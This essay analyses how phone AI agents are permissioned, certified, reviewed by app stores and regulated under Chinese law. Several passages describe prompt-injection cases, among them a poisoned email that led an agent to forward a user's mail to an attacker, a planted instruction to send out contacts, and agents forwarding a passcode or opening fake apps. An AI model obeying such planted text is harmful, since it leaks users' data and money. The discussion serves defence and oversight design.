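When the user gives a command, one component of AgentSentry turns it into a structured description of the task, and another uses ready-made templates to write a short set of rules. Each rule allows or denies a combination of agent, resource, operation and context. The resource can be as specific as emails from one address, and the context ties the rule to one task and its lifetime. AgentSentry blocks anything that no rule allows, and withdraws the permissions when the task ends.

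For the ride, the rules might allow the agent to read the location and use one app's booking functions. If a driver's message contained an instruction to send out the user's contacts, the agent might follow it, but the attempt would fail because no rule allows access to contacts. The main attraction of this design is that it doesn't rely on the model recognizing an attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* makes the same argument about credentials. An agent can't misuse one it never received, so the protection should hold as models improve.

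Cai and colleagues tested AgentSentry on one scenario in an Android emulator, the app registration with the poisoned email. Without AgentSentry, the agent forwarded the user's emails to the attacker. AgentSentry blocked the forwarding but still let the agent read the code and complete the registration. This shows that the mechanism can work, but one attack on one task is too little to estimate how often it would fail or block something the user wanted.

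AgentSentry's permissions would be harder to enforce on agents that operate apps through the screen. A rule against sending email is easy to enforce when the agent calls a function named "send". If the agent taps a spot on the screen instead, AgentSentry would have to work out that the spot is a send button. Denying an agent permission to read data is also less effective when it sees the whole screen.

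The rules also have to match what the user meant. A request like "sort out my trip" could involve email, a calendar, a hotel and a refund. If the software interprets the request narrowly, the agent can't finish the task, and if it interprets it broadly, the agent again gets permissions it doesn't need.

### Aura: taking the screen away from the agent

Zou and colleagues go further with Aura, a design for a phone operating system. Its main agent, the system agent, interprets the user's request and makes a plan but doesn't operate any apps. Separate app agents, each confined to its own app or service, carry out the steps through structured interfaces. A protected part of the operating system, the agent kernel, checks everything that passes between them.

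Each agent carries a digital identity card, signed by a registry that phone makers, operating-system companies and other parties would run. In simplified notation, the card is

C = Sign(ID ‖ K ‖ S_max)

where ID identifies the developer, the app and the user, K is the agent's public key, and S_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever request. The symbol ‖ means that the registry joins the items together before signing them. For each step of a task, a language model works out the permissions required, P_req. The kernel then checks whether P_req ⊆ S_max, that is, whether every requested permission is inside the agent's limit. A calculator that asks for contacts fails at once. If the request is within the limit but the agent doesn't yet hold the permission, the kernel asks the user.

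Some actions always trigger a pause, including payments, installing software, reading contacts and sending data over the internet. The kernel tracks which data came from outside, such as text from a web page, and blocks that data from filling in the details of such an action until the user physically approves. It also checks that data goes only to internet addresses on the agent's approved list. A language model then checks whether the action fits the original request, and either allows it or refers it to the user.

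The agent would never pay for the ride under T/SIA065-2025, but it could in Aura, where a language model would help decide whether to ask the user first. This is more convenient, but it means a serious decision again depends partly on a model that can make mistakes. In an optional faster mode, an agent can repeat a type of action it has already passed a check for while the new check runs in the background. If the new check fails, the kernel withdraws the agent's trusted status and alerts the user, but the payment may already have gone through.

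The evaluation compared Aura with two modes of the Doubao assistant, Standard and Pro, on 80 tasks from an existing safety benchmark:

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 26 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Harmful instructions carried out | 19 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Average time per ordinary task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

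These results look very good for Aura, but they provide little evidence about permissions. Only ten of the 45 high-risk tasks involved prompt injection, and both Doubao modes already resisted all ten. Aura's advantage came from the other 35 tasks, which covered ethics, offensive content, bias and private information. In one, the assistant added an approving comment to a hateful post. Preventing that mainly requires judging content, because an assistant with permission to post comments could still do it. A case closer to permissions involved a memo containing a passcode and a note not to share it. The Doubao assistant forwarded the passcode, while Aura's check blocked the message.

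The conditions also favored Aura, which ran on a simulated phone with mock interfaces built for the test, while Doubao had to navigate real screens. Much of the gain in speed and reliability probably comes from the interfaces, which app companies would have to agree to build. One of Aura's two failures on ordinary tasks occurred because its safety check wrongly classified a harmless action as dangerous.

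### What a certificate could cover

Aura's registry would be a kind of certifier, since it determines which permissions an agent may ever request. Certification lets an app company or a buyer rely on someone else's examination instead of repeating it. The examiner could assess the device, the agent or the set of permissions, and China has made most progress with devices.

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies published GB/Z 177-2026, which grades phones, computers, televisions and other devices by how well their AI performs. The standard has four levels, L1 to L4, but L4 has no requirements yet, according to *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. SESEC notes that the standard is technical guidance without legal force, but expects its grades to influence the market because the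 industry ministry plans to base a product catalogue on it.

A working group of the China Computer Industry Association announced the first results on 17 July 2026, according to IT之家's *人工智能终端智能化分级首批测试结果公布* (2026). Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) counts 66 devices from 17 companies at Level 3 and calls this a significant regulatory step. Manufacturers volunteered their products, so a phone missing from the list, such as the second Doubao phone, didn't necessarily fail.

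An L3 grade shows that a phone can get things done. According to 张 (2026), in *AI Agent手机下半场，国标L3只是起点*, the phone must complete at least 80% of tool-using tasks at the required difficulty, across at least three typical situations. By default it has five minutes for each task and up to three attempts. None of this measures whether the phone holds too many permissions or obeys a planted instruction. A buyer who takes L3 for a safety certificate would be making a mistake that the manufacturers' advertising does little to prevent. (The grade is also separate from the state filing that an AI service needs.)

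L4 is meant for devices and agents that work together. 张 suggests L4 remains empty because nobody has settled whether one agent can pass its permissions to another, or who is responsible for a failure.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has begun testing agents themselves. In March 2026 its terminal laboratory released M-ARC, a tool with 96 special rules for examining phone agents. CAICT reports that 47 of them concern phone-specific risks such as acting without confirmation and abusing accessibility services. The laboratory had tested two mainstream phone agents and was starting to write an evaluation specification.

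M-ARC analyzes an app's code and models its behavior, which is a good way to find that an agent has no confirmation step before a payment. It's less likely to reveal how the language model will respond to a product description that contains an instruction to buy something else. Testing that requires running the agent against attacks.

Xiaomi's agent miclaw passed a separate CAICT evaluation of phone assistants in April. TechNode's *Xiaomi miclaw becomes one of the first to pass China's CAICT* (2026) calls this a regulatory approval, but it relies on Xiaomi's announcement and mainly describes what the agent can do. In October, Xiaomi received what CAICT called the industry's first testing certificate for an agent across a company's full range of devices.

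App companies most want to know what an agent can do inside their apps, and certifying its permission set would answer that. A draft industry standard from CAICT, which includes requirements for agents' identity and access control, comes closest to such certification. CAICT (2026) lists Honor, OPPO, vivo, ZTE, Apple, Samsung, Tencent and ByteDance's Douyin among the companies that commented at a meeting in April. Including both phone makers and app companies is an improvement on the drafting of T/SIA065-2025. But because CAICT's laboratory drafts the requirements, builds the testing tool and examines the products, outsiders would need to see its methods and failures before relying on its certificates.

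A certifier could also use international test methods. In *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) at China Mobile propose 55 measures in four areas and ways to test agents under attack. They submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet.

### When the model changes

Certificates for ordinary technology usually apply to a particular version. PSA Certified, an international security scheme, issued a *Security Assurance Certificate* (2025) for Xiaomi's Vela software that lists the two versions it covers. The *Letter of Approval* (2024) from EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, covers contactless payments on the Xiaomi 14T Pro. It lists version 1.0 of the phone's operating system and expires after three years. Neither document concerns agents,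 but both show how certifiers deal with products that change.

The L3 grade likewise applies to one device with particular hardware and software, as 张 explains. This works less well for agents, because L3 allows complex reasoning to run on the provider's servers, where the provider can replace the model without changing anything on the phone. The version number on the certificate would still match, even though the agent would no longer be the one the laboratory tested.

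A newer model isn't necessarily better in every respect. Zou and colleagues found that Doubao's Pro mode, which uses more reasoning, failed some tasks that the Standard mode completed. Pro also carried out 10 of 15 ethically problematic tasks, compared with 9 for Standard. A difference of one task means little by itself, but it doesn't support the assumption that an upgraded model can keep its predecessor's certificate.

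Providers update their models so often that running a full test on each new version would be slow and expensive. Certifiers could instead repeat a smaller set of attack tests after each update and reserve the full examination for major changes. CAICT has invited phone makers and agent developers to connect to M-ARC for regular monitoring, which could serve this purpose if it covered the model's behavior as well as the app's code.

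Limits enforced outside the model would need less retesting. If the operating system prevents an agent from making payments or reading contacts, a new model can't change that, so a certificate for those limits could stay valid until the phone's software or the agent's permissions change. The part of the certificate that describes how well the agent behaves within its limits would still expire when the model changes.

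## Review by device makers, operating-system owners and app stores

Google, Apple and the phone makers set most of the limits that an operating system enforces on agents. They review apps before admitting them to their stores, decide which programs get powerful permissions, and can later remove an app or withdraw a permission. They write the rules themselves and can change them when they like.

A store reviewer mainly sees what the developer submits, such as the app, a description of its features and a demonstration account. The reviewer learns less about an agent this way than about an ordinary app, because the provider can replace the model after the review. Controls on the phone, however, can apply every time the agent runs.

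### Google Play's ban on autonomous agents

Google Play, the main Android app store outside China, accepts many uses of accessibility services, but Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits any use "that enables an app to autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still run automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, such as silencing the phone whenever it connects to a car. They may not use accessibility services to plan and make a taxi booking autonomously.

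Apps whose main purpose is to help disabled people are exempt. A voice assistant for the general public doesn't qualify, even if it helps some people who can't use their hands.

The developer of any other app that uses accessibility services must tell Google why the app needs them and what data it collects. The developer must also provide a video that shows the app asking for consent, what happens if the user refuses, and the feature in use. If the use changes, the developer has to file again. Google may suspend the app or close the developer's account for undeclared or deceptive uses.

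The explicit ban on autonomous use took effect on January 28, 2026. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) presents the ban as a clarification of existing rules. The stated reason is that apps that act autonomously can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2026), in force since July 15, keeps the ban.

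A store's rules don't bind apps that users download elsewhere, but Advanced Protection Mode, a single switch that turns on Android's strongest defenses, works on the phone itself. In Android 17 it removes accessibility access from every app that isn't labeled as an accessibility tool, according to Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) reports that a February test version refused new grants of this access, revoked existing ones and grayed out the affected apps in the settings.

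The mode disables harmless customization apps along with dangerous ones. It's optional, and Google designed it for people at high risk of attack. For other owners of Android 17 phones, Google planned a milder measure for the second half of 2026, which would monitor phones for suspicious patterns and warn users about apps that abuse accessibility permissions.

### Gemini's screen automation on the Galaxy S26

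While Google was closing accessibility services to agents, it was also building Computer Control, a part of Android that lets an assistant operate other apps through their screens. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the phone maker must have preloaded the assistant, which also needs a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) reports, based on Android's code, that the operating system grants this permission only to apps whose signing certificates are on a built-in list. In practice, Google or the phone maker decides which apps get it.

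A request for a ride goes through these steps:

1. The assistant asks Android for a session and names the apps it wants to use, up to six. Android allows one session at a time.
2. Android asks the user for permission to automate those apps.
3. Android opens the ride-hailing app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. The assistant captures images of this display and sends taps, swipes and text to it, while the owner can use the phone for something else.
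4. The assistant hands control to the user for steps such as confirming the booking. The user can also take over at any time.

Capturing the virtual display should expose less than capturing the phone's main screen, because a private chat open on the main screen doesn't appear on the virtual display. The code that Android Authority examined also lets Android stop a session from opening other apps. But a session can include several apps, so an agent could still carry data from one to another, as the open-source agents did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

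Gemini, Google's assistant, was the first to use the framework. On February 25, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced a preview for Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some of Google's Pixel 10 phones. The preview was limited to food delivery, groceries and rides in the United States and Korea, and it began in March with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks.

Google has never published the full list of apps, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found it on Android phones. By November 12 it had 114 entries, plus 20 more on a test version of Android. Travel, shopping and office apps had joined the original categories, and Google was extending task automation to the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Gemini can't yet operate some of the listed apps, such as Microsoft Word and Outlook.

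Each entry on Google's list pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a counterfeit Uber app wouldn't qualify. The Doubao assistant lacked such a check when it opened fake copies of WeChat and Gmail. Because the list comes from Google's servers, Google can add or remove an app without updating the phone's software. Eight apps appeared on the list within two days in November.

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists two kinds of interruption:

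- **The user takes control.** Gemini may pause and leave the user to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or finalize a transaction.
- **The user confirms.** Gemini aims to ask before it sends a message, such as one to a driver, or changes details such as a delivery address.

When Siddiqui ordered food through the Indian delivery app Zomato, Gemini filled the cart and stopped at payment. Google doesn't promise that Gemini will always stop there. It warns on its help page that Gemini could complete a purchase without permission, by mistake or because of planted text, and it makes the user responsible for the result.

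The handover to the user before payment seems to be a weaker safeguard than the limit on apps. Android itself checks which apps a session may use, but Google describes the handover as something the assistant can do, and there is no sign that Android enforces it. Users can set screen automation to "Ask every time" or "Do not allow", and can watch a task live and stop it.

The virtual display also doesn't determine who can see the screenshots. According to a notice that 9to5Google found in a test version of the Google app, trained reviewers see screenshots of Gemini's work if the user has left a setting called Keep Activity on.

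### Apple and Microsoft

Apple restricts other companies' agents much more tightly on the iPhone. Its *App Review Guidelines* let apps use only functions that Apple has made public, and none of these lets a downloaded app operate other apps by simulating taps. Apps also may not read or write data outside their own storage area, or download code that changes what they or other apps do. Apple reviews apps before publication and can reject them, remove them from the store or expel the developer.

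These rules predate the current agents and fit them badly. In March 2026 Apple began blocking updates to some popular "vibe coding" apps, which build software from a user's description, because they broke the rule on code. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) relays a report that Apple was designing a way to allow agents while keeping its security and privacy standards. In December, *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Apple had discussed a store for agents, and that downloading an iPhone app could automatically install a companion agent for it.

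Apple's assistant, Siri, works through actions that apps choose to offer. Developers can test custom actions in trial versions of iOS 27.3 but can't submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring, according to *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers* (Rijo, 2026).

Computers are more open because their owners have always installed software from many places. Apps in the Mac App Store must run in a sandbox and may not ask for full administrative ("root") privileges, but a Mac owner can install an agent from elsewhere and allow it to control other programs. Windows lets an ordinary desktop program send clicks and typing to other programs, except those running with higher privileges. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a more contained setup, off by default, that gives an agent its own account and a separate workspace.

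OpenClaw needs neither company's approval to run on a computer, so Apple's customers can run it on a Mac even though Apple keeps it off the iPhone. This difference is hard to explain by security alone. A better explanation is that Mac users and developers would resist losing a freedom they never had on the iPhone.

### Why review works differently in China

Google Play doesn't operate in China, so its ban on autonomous agents doesn't apply to the stores that Chinese Android users rely on. Each large phone maker runs its own store and system software, and preloads its own agent. In September 2026, Oppo, Vivo and Honor presented new operating systems that give agents access to apps, personal data and device functions, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese phone makers integrate agentic AI into new models* (2026).

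An agent provider has to negotiate with each phone maker separately. Most phone makers refused to give ByteDance deep access. Their refusals were a form of review, but they followed no published standard, and ZTE's decision to grant access did not bind the others.

Chinese phone makers' own agents face even less scrutiny. Elsewhere, a company that wants Google's apps and store on its phones has to accept Google's conditions. A Chinese phone maker can exempt its own assistant from its rules, as some in the Nanfang institute's study apparently did for accessibility permissions.

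Apple is the exception, since it controls the iPhone's operating system and app store in China as it does elsewhere. It has talked with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent about connecting apps to Siri, but MacRumors reports that the three companies don't want to end up paying Apple fees.

### When the reviewer has its own agent

Google's explicit ban on autonomous use of accessibility services took effect four weeks before Google announced that Gemini would operate apps on the Galaxy S26. A rival can't offer an agent on Google Play that operates the Uber app through accessibility services, and it can't use Computer Control unless a phone maker preloads its assistant. On many phones the preloaded assistant is Gemini, and Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells app developers that under Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control".

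Google's security concern is older than Gemini, although the timing looks bad. In 2017, when it had no phone agent to protect, Google told developers to stop using accessibility services for anything except helping disabled people. Malware does use these services to steal money. Android Authority's *Google hits pause on new Google Play accessibility services enforcement* (2017) reported that Google then paused enforcement for 30 days to consider other "responsible and innovative uses". The pause also shows how easily a company can suspend its own rule.

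The better defense of Google is that only the system's owner can enforce limits while an agent runs. A store reviewer can't monitor an agent on millions of phones, and an agent provider can only promise restraint, as ByteDance did over secure screens. Android can confine an agent to named apps. It can also show a notice that the user can't dismiss while Gemini works, as Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes. An accessibility service isn't comparably confined to one task.

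This is a good argument for having Android enforce the limits. It doesn't justify reserving Computer Control for preloaded assistants, because the virtual display and the permission dialog would restrict a rival's agent just as well. Preloading means that a known company has vouched for the assistant, and opening such a powerful permission to every developer would attract malware posing as assistants. But a demanding entry test could reduce that risk, and Google could apply the same test to Gemini. Google says it wants third-party developers to be able to build agents on Android, which the European Union's decision on Android also addresses.

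Control of the app list raises a similar problem. In India, Gemini can order through Zomato and the grocery app Blinkit, but not through their rivals Swiggy and Zepto, which aren't on the list. Google may not have finished testing them, but it publishes neither the list nor the criteria for inclusion, so Swiggy's customers can't know the reason. In the meantime, Gemini can send orders to its competitor Zomato but not to Swiggy.

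Apple is writing the rules for other companies' agents while rebuilding Siri to compete with them, and its conflict of interest also involves commissions. According to MacRumors, Apple has told some developers that connecting to Siri will be free of commission at first but that it might charge later. A developer that relies on Siri for bookings by then will have little bargaining power.

### Outside checks on the reviewer

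Google is making it easier for users to see what agents do. It plans to show which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. A test version of Android in August added an "Agents" page, which will probably include agents from other companies, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026). These records could help users notice when an agent, including Google's own Gemini, has used an app it shouldn't have.

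Google also says that outside experts audit key parts of its AI security code, some of which is open source. A public ledger lets anyone check that a Google app is a version Google meant to release, which makes it harder to put a secretly altered assistant on someone's phone. The ledger doesn't show whether Google treats competing agents fairly.

Competing app stores only partly limit Apple's control over apps. Apple allows iPhone apps from outside its store in the European Union and Japan, and in June 2026 it changed its wording to "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas (2026). Apple also reviews these apps, through a process called notarization, and the April 2026 guidelines apply the rules on public functions and outside data to them. A developer who avoids Apple's store may therefore still be unable to offer an agent that operates other apps.

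Large app companies can apply pressure by withholding their cooperation, as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may do over fees. A small developer can't do this if Google or Apple refuses its agent. Its best hope is a competition authority or court with the power to order access.

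## Whether the app must agree as well as the user

A company may object to an agent operating its app, even if the phone maker built the agent into the operating system and the user switched it on. Dual authorization is the rule that an agent needs consent from both the user and the app's company before it operates the app. To book a taxi, for example, the agent would need permission from both the passenger and the ride-hailing company. Opponents of the rule think the passenger's permission is enough. No Chinese statute expressly settles the matter, and the industry's texts contradict one another.

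### Three voluntary texts

The China Software Industry Association has taken both sides on whether the app must agree. Its April 2025 group standard T/SIA050-2025, *Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services*, covers agents that use accessibility services or other system permissions to carry out tasks in apps. These agents must get "dual authorization", first from the app and then from the user.

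The same standard bars an operating system from using its privileges to take an app's data or call its functions before the app has authorized this. Eight months later, ZTE and ByteDance released a phone that did roughly what this clause forbids.

The rules on accessibility services are less consistent. One clause lets an agent use them if its privacy policy states the purpose. Another reserves them for disabled people and others who need special assistance, and forbids misusing them to read screens and simulate taps. A taxi-booking assistant for the general public could satisfy the first clause and still break the second.

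In October 2025, the association issued T/SIA065-2025, the standard on agents' behavior, with the opposite rule. Under two of its clauses, "third-party apps should not require additional authorization" that hinders the user's control. The new standard does not withdraw or mention the old one.

A change of drafters explains little of this. Three names appear on both lists of drafters, as do Beihang University, Beijing Jiaotong University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Beijing's software association. The telecom company China Unicom and a security subsidiary of China Telecom helped draft only the April text. But Sacks describes the state telecom companies as competing with private internet platforms over agent standards, so they had no obvious reason to favor the apps.

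The October clause is also weaker than it looks. It addresses app companies, but T/SIA065 applies only to those who design, develop and operate agents. The clause's wording is open to dispute too, since a bank could argue that an extra check protects the user's control instead of hindering it.

The third text appeared on 1 December 2025, the day the M153 went on sale. The Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee issued guidelines under which agents "must not bypass verification measures of third-party apps by simulating user behavior", as Lv and colleagues reported. According to DoNews's *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (2026), an agent must also have both consents, identify itself in a recognizable way and work through standard interfaces. (DoNews credits these guidelines with establishing dual authorization, but T/SIA050 had used the term in April.)

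All three texts are voluntary but could matter in court. A 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court lets Chinese judges consult industry associations' rules when deciding whether a company has breached business ethics. An app company can cite the April standard and the December guidelines, and an agent provider can cite the October standard.

The national cybersecurity standards committee could have more influence than any of these bodies. From 29 July to 12 August 2026, it sought comments on a draft guide to the security of agents' interactions (Digital Policy Alert, *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*). The draft covers identity authentication and access control (MLex, *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard*, 2026), but it too only recommends safeguards.

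### The case for the user's consent alone

The fullest public case against dual authorization came from a seminar at Fudan University's law school in Shanghai, which 宁 (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外*, reported on 4 September. The speakers started from the idea that an agent is its user's tool. Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law, argued that today's agents have little will of their own, so an agent that fetches its user's data from an app is carrying out the user's wishes. (Whether the law should treat an agent's acts as its user's is also central to liability.)

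Liang Chenying, a lecturer at a police university in Shanghai, applied this idea to the phone itself. Liang argued that if a user has authorized access on their own device, requiring the platform's approval gives the platform a second veto over that device (言, 2026, *AI开放接入已成全球竞争规则，AI智能体操作手机不需要平台“二次点头”*). Qu Ran of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences argued that consumers' freedom of choice covers comparing and sifting products as well as the final purchase, so shoppers shouldn't lose a tool for comparing products just because it is AI.

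*AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), by an associate professor at Wuhan University's law school, illustrates the effect of dual authorization with a user who asks an agent to find and book a flight. The user may lawfully press the search button by hand, but an agent that presses it on the user's instructions breaks the rules if the app has not agreed.

Another objection to requiring the app's agreement is that an agent provider can't realistically negotiate with thousands of app companies, some of which are its competitors. The Wuhan scholar expects this requirement to hurt users, such as older people who need help registering at a hospital. DoNews says that in systems where developers must opt in, small developers may not be able to afford the work, so agents would end up operating only the leading apps.

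Ning reports a basic consensus at the seminar that platforms shouldn't demand a second authorization when an agent is only running errands through the screen, with an exception for payments and similar matters. Ning names nine speakers: six academics, two lawyers in private practice and the chief legal officer of an electronic signature company. The consensus is useful evidence of how these lawyers think, but it was easier to reach because none of the speakers represented an app company that had blocked an agent.

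The article's headline leans the same way, calling dual authorization a "garden wall" against agents. A section billed as covering Chinese precedents for the view that screen automation needs no second authorization discusses only American and European cases. The article doesn't mention the order that a Guangzhou court had issued against an agent four months earlier.

The argument from the user's consent also depends on the user knowing what they agreed to. The legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026), in *亚马逊赢得法院禁令*, points out that people often know only the task they have set. They can't predict which steps an agent will take or what the results will be, and they have no fine-grained controls. A user who asks an agent to book a taxi has not obviously agreed to everything the agent captures while booking it.

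Supporters of user consent disagree about what form it should take. Liang wants a user's general authorization to become the legal basis for an agent's access to all apps. The Wuhan scholar would limit each authorization to a specific task, let the user withdraw it and have the agent keep records. The narrower version is more persuasive, because general consent would cover the steps that the user can't foresee.

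### The case for asking the app

App companies' supporters rely on four things: contracts, security, other people's data and the money that companies have put into their services.

A platform's terms of service usually forbid automated access except through its official interfaces, according to Zhang. The user accepted those terms when opening the account. The Wuhan scholar replies that article 497 of China's Civil Code, which can invalidate unfair standard terms, should stop a platform from using them to shut out a user's agent. That argument may work against a clause that bans every kind of assistance, but a court could well uphold one that bans only uncontrolled automation. The contract also binds only the platform and the user, so the platform can suspend the user's account but needs some other legal ground to sue the agent provider.

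**Security.** When an agent operates a delivery app, it may be unclear who is responsible if a customer's address and phone number leak. *智能体第一案，判了什么* (2026), a commentary on the news site TMTPost, argues that a platform can't be responsible for its data protection or content checks if an agent can bypass them. The evidence on fraud checks and prompt injection makes this a serious point. Requiring the app company's permission doesn't by itself make an agent safer, but it lets the company attach conditions, such as a spending limit or a duty to keep logs. A rule that agents must identify themselves would give the company part of this protection without giving it a veto.

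An agent that reads a user's chats also sees messages from other people. That is a good reason to keep agents out of chats, but it does little to justify requiring the app's consent as well as the user's, because neither Tencent nor the user can consent on behalf of the user's friends.

**Investment.** The consultancy Frost & Sullivan (2026) warned in a white paper on "invasive agents" that apps could become mere "execution layers" beneath system-level agents, and called for dual authorization. Its wording shows that it sympathizes with the apps. Still, agents threaten the advertising income that helps pay for a shopping app's listings, reviews and customer service.

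The Wuhan scholar plays down this threat, arguing that if a user tells an agent to sit through an advertisement, the advertisement plays and the platform gets paid, much as if the user had started it and left the room. The comparison is weak because advertisers pay on the expectation that most viewers will stay, and they would stop paying if software did the watching. However, the loss of advertising income is an argument for a fee or a share of revenue, and the law doesn't normally guarantee a company its existing way of making money.

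### Personal information law

China's Personal Information Protection Law gives more support to the view that the user's consent is enough. Article 13 lists the individual's consent first among the lawful grounds for handling personal information. The Wuhan scholar argues that requiring the platform's consent as well would give the platform a veto that the statute doesn't contain. This seems right for the user's own data, but the law governs who may handle personal data and doesn't oblige a company to let software operate its app.

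In *China Entrepreneur*'s *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026), Zhai argues that data portability, the right to move one's data from one service to another, makes the app's authorization unnecessary. But the statute only lets people ask a company to transfer their personal information to another company of their choice, if the transfer meets conditions set by the internet regulator. That covers transferring past taxi receipts but not booking a new taxi, because the agent booking it is using a service rather than moving data.

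Article 6 of the law also limits agent providers to the minimum information that a task needs. In the Wuhan scholar's example, an agent that books a train ticket may not look through chats or photos. This is hard to guarantee when an agent captures the whole screen. Wang Yuan, a data law scholar whom Sacks cites, doubts that consent can work in its present form, because with an autonomous agent no one can determine in advance what the information will end up being used for. Wang proposes letting users adjust their consent as the task develops, but warns that too many pop-ups would defeat the purpose.

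So a provider with the user's consent may still break this law, whether or not the app has agreed.

### Unfair competition law

Dual authorization came from unfair competition cases in which one company had taken data held by another. Courts at first had no specific statute to apply, so they relied on the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Zhang describes an early, strict form called triple authorization, in which the user had to authorize both the platform and the third party, and the platform also had to authorize the third party. Courts have since allowed users some freedom to move their own data if this doesn't harm the platform.

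The Wuhan scholar objects to turning these rulings into a general rule for agents. Judges made them to correct harm that had already happened between particular competitors, whereas dual authorization would require permission before any harm occurred. The 2025 revision of the law partly supports this objection. Article 13(3) forbids a business to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion, or evading or breaking technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. It does not expressly require the business to ask first.

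But the same article helps an app company that has put up a barrier. If the company blocks automated taps and the agent disguises them, the agent provider has arguably evaded a technical protection. The company then has something close to a veto, even though the statute doesn't mention its consent. A company that has done nothing to keep agents out has a much weaker claim.

The Guangzhou Internet Court's order of 30 April 2026 fits this reading. The TMTPost commentary calls it China's first interim injunction concerning an agent. The plaintiff, a platform, complained that an open-source agent had used accessibility services without authorization to get around its technical protections and automate actions. The court ordered the defendant to:

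- stop offering the software for download
- stop evading the protections
- delete its tutorials and the data concerned.

The defendant argued that the software was open-source and non-commercial, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

The order is the most direct Chinese ruling on the question, and it went against the agent. But DoNews overstates it in concluding that the court endorsed dual authorization. The court stopped software that evades a barrier, which is different from requiring every agent to ask every app in advance. The order is also interim, so it doesn't finally decide the case. And because it concerned accessibility services, it leaves open whether a tap injected by the phone's own operating system counts as evasion.

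Yicai's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026) describes a case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model in September 2026. The case concerned a device that refreshed a delivery platform's app and grabbed orders for couriers much faster than they could by hand. A court in Guangzhou's Huangpu district found unfair competition and ordered the device's seller to pay the platform's operators 3 million yuan.

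This case weakens the Wuhan scholar's argument about the flight. Couriers could lawfully tap the button themselves, but the seller of a machine that tapped it for them had to pay damages because the machine harmed honest couriers, customers and merchants. An agent that snatches concert tickets or collects shopping rewards around the clock might do similar harm, though one that books a single seat for its owner does not.

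In the other case, a company had converted someone else's online product into a different format and inserted its own services. The court objected to the company systematically replacing the product's core functions, beyond what was necessary, to make money from those services. An assistant that only operates a shopping app does much less than this. One that used the app's listings to send buyers to the agent provider's own shop would be closer to what the court objected to, which is a particular concern for ByteDance.

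The Supreme People's Court also told judges to apply the law's general and catch-all clauses cautiously. Agent providers can cite that instruction against a broad rule of dual authorization, but it helps them less against the specific ban on evading technical protections.

Lawyers on both sides also cite Amazon's US lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity in support of their positions. The pro-platform commentaries by Zhang and TMTPost rely on an injunction in that case that an appeals court set aside in August 2026, so that part of their argument is out of date.

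### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is a greater risk for app companies. Zhai told the Fudan seminar that some of the largest platforms resemble essential facilities, which competitors can't do without. A dominant platform that refuses other companies' agents without good reason risks breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law. He thought the unfair competition law's ban on "malicious incompatibility" could also be used. It prohibits a company from deliberately stopping its product from working with another's.

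However, antitrust law can't produce a general rule that the user's consent is enough. It applies only to companies with a dominant market position, so it could plausibly reach WeChat but not a small restaurant-booking app. Jiang Guoqiang, a Shanghai lawyer at the seminar, said dominance is relatively hard to prove in China. Even a dominant company may refuse an agent for a good reason. Jiang would ask whether a refusal is proportionate and whether it treats agents equally, to separate real security concerns from commercial ones.

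Equal treatment is awkward for Alibaba, whose payment app Alipay introduced an assistant called A Bao in June 2026 that carries out tasks in outside merchants' mini-programs (small apps inside Alipay). Zhang's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026) explains that A Bao uses interfaces where merchants have built them and otherwise reads the screen and simulates taps. Alipay includes all merchants' services by default, and users who switch to the AI version authorize A Bao to use all of them unless they turn off each permission in the settings. Payments and medical insurance still need separate confirmation.

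Alibaba uses screen automation on merchants that haven't individually agreed to it, while its apps refuse to let ByteDance do the same to them. DoNews distinguishes the two cases because Alipay is managing its own ecosystem, whereas the Doubao assistant operates apps that ByteDance doesn't host. That difference may justify different security checks, but automating merchants without their individual agreement is hard to reconcile with a principle that every app must agree before an agent operates it.

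Tencent has been more consistent. It requires WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, to have the developer's permission and then the user's, and it doesn't let the assistant post to a user's social feed or send mass messages.

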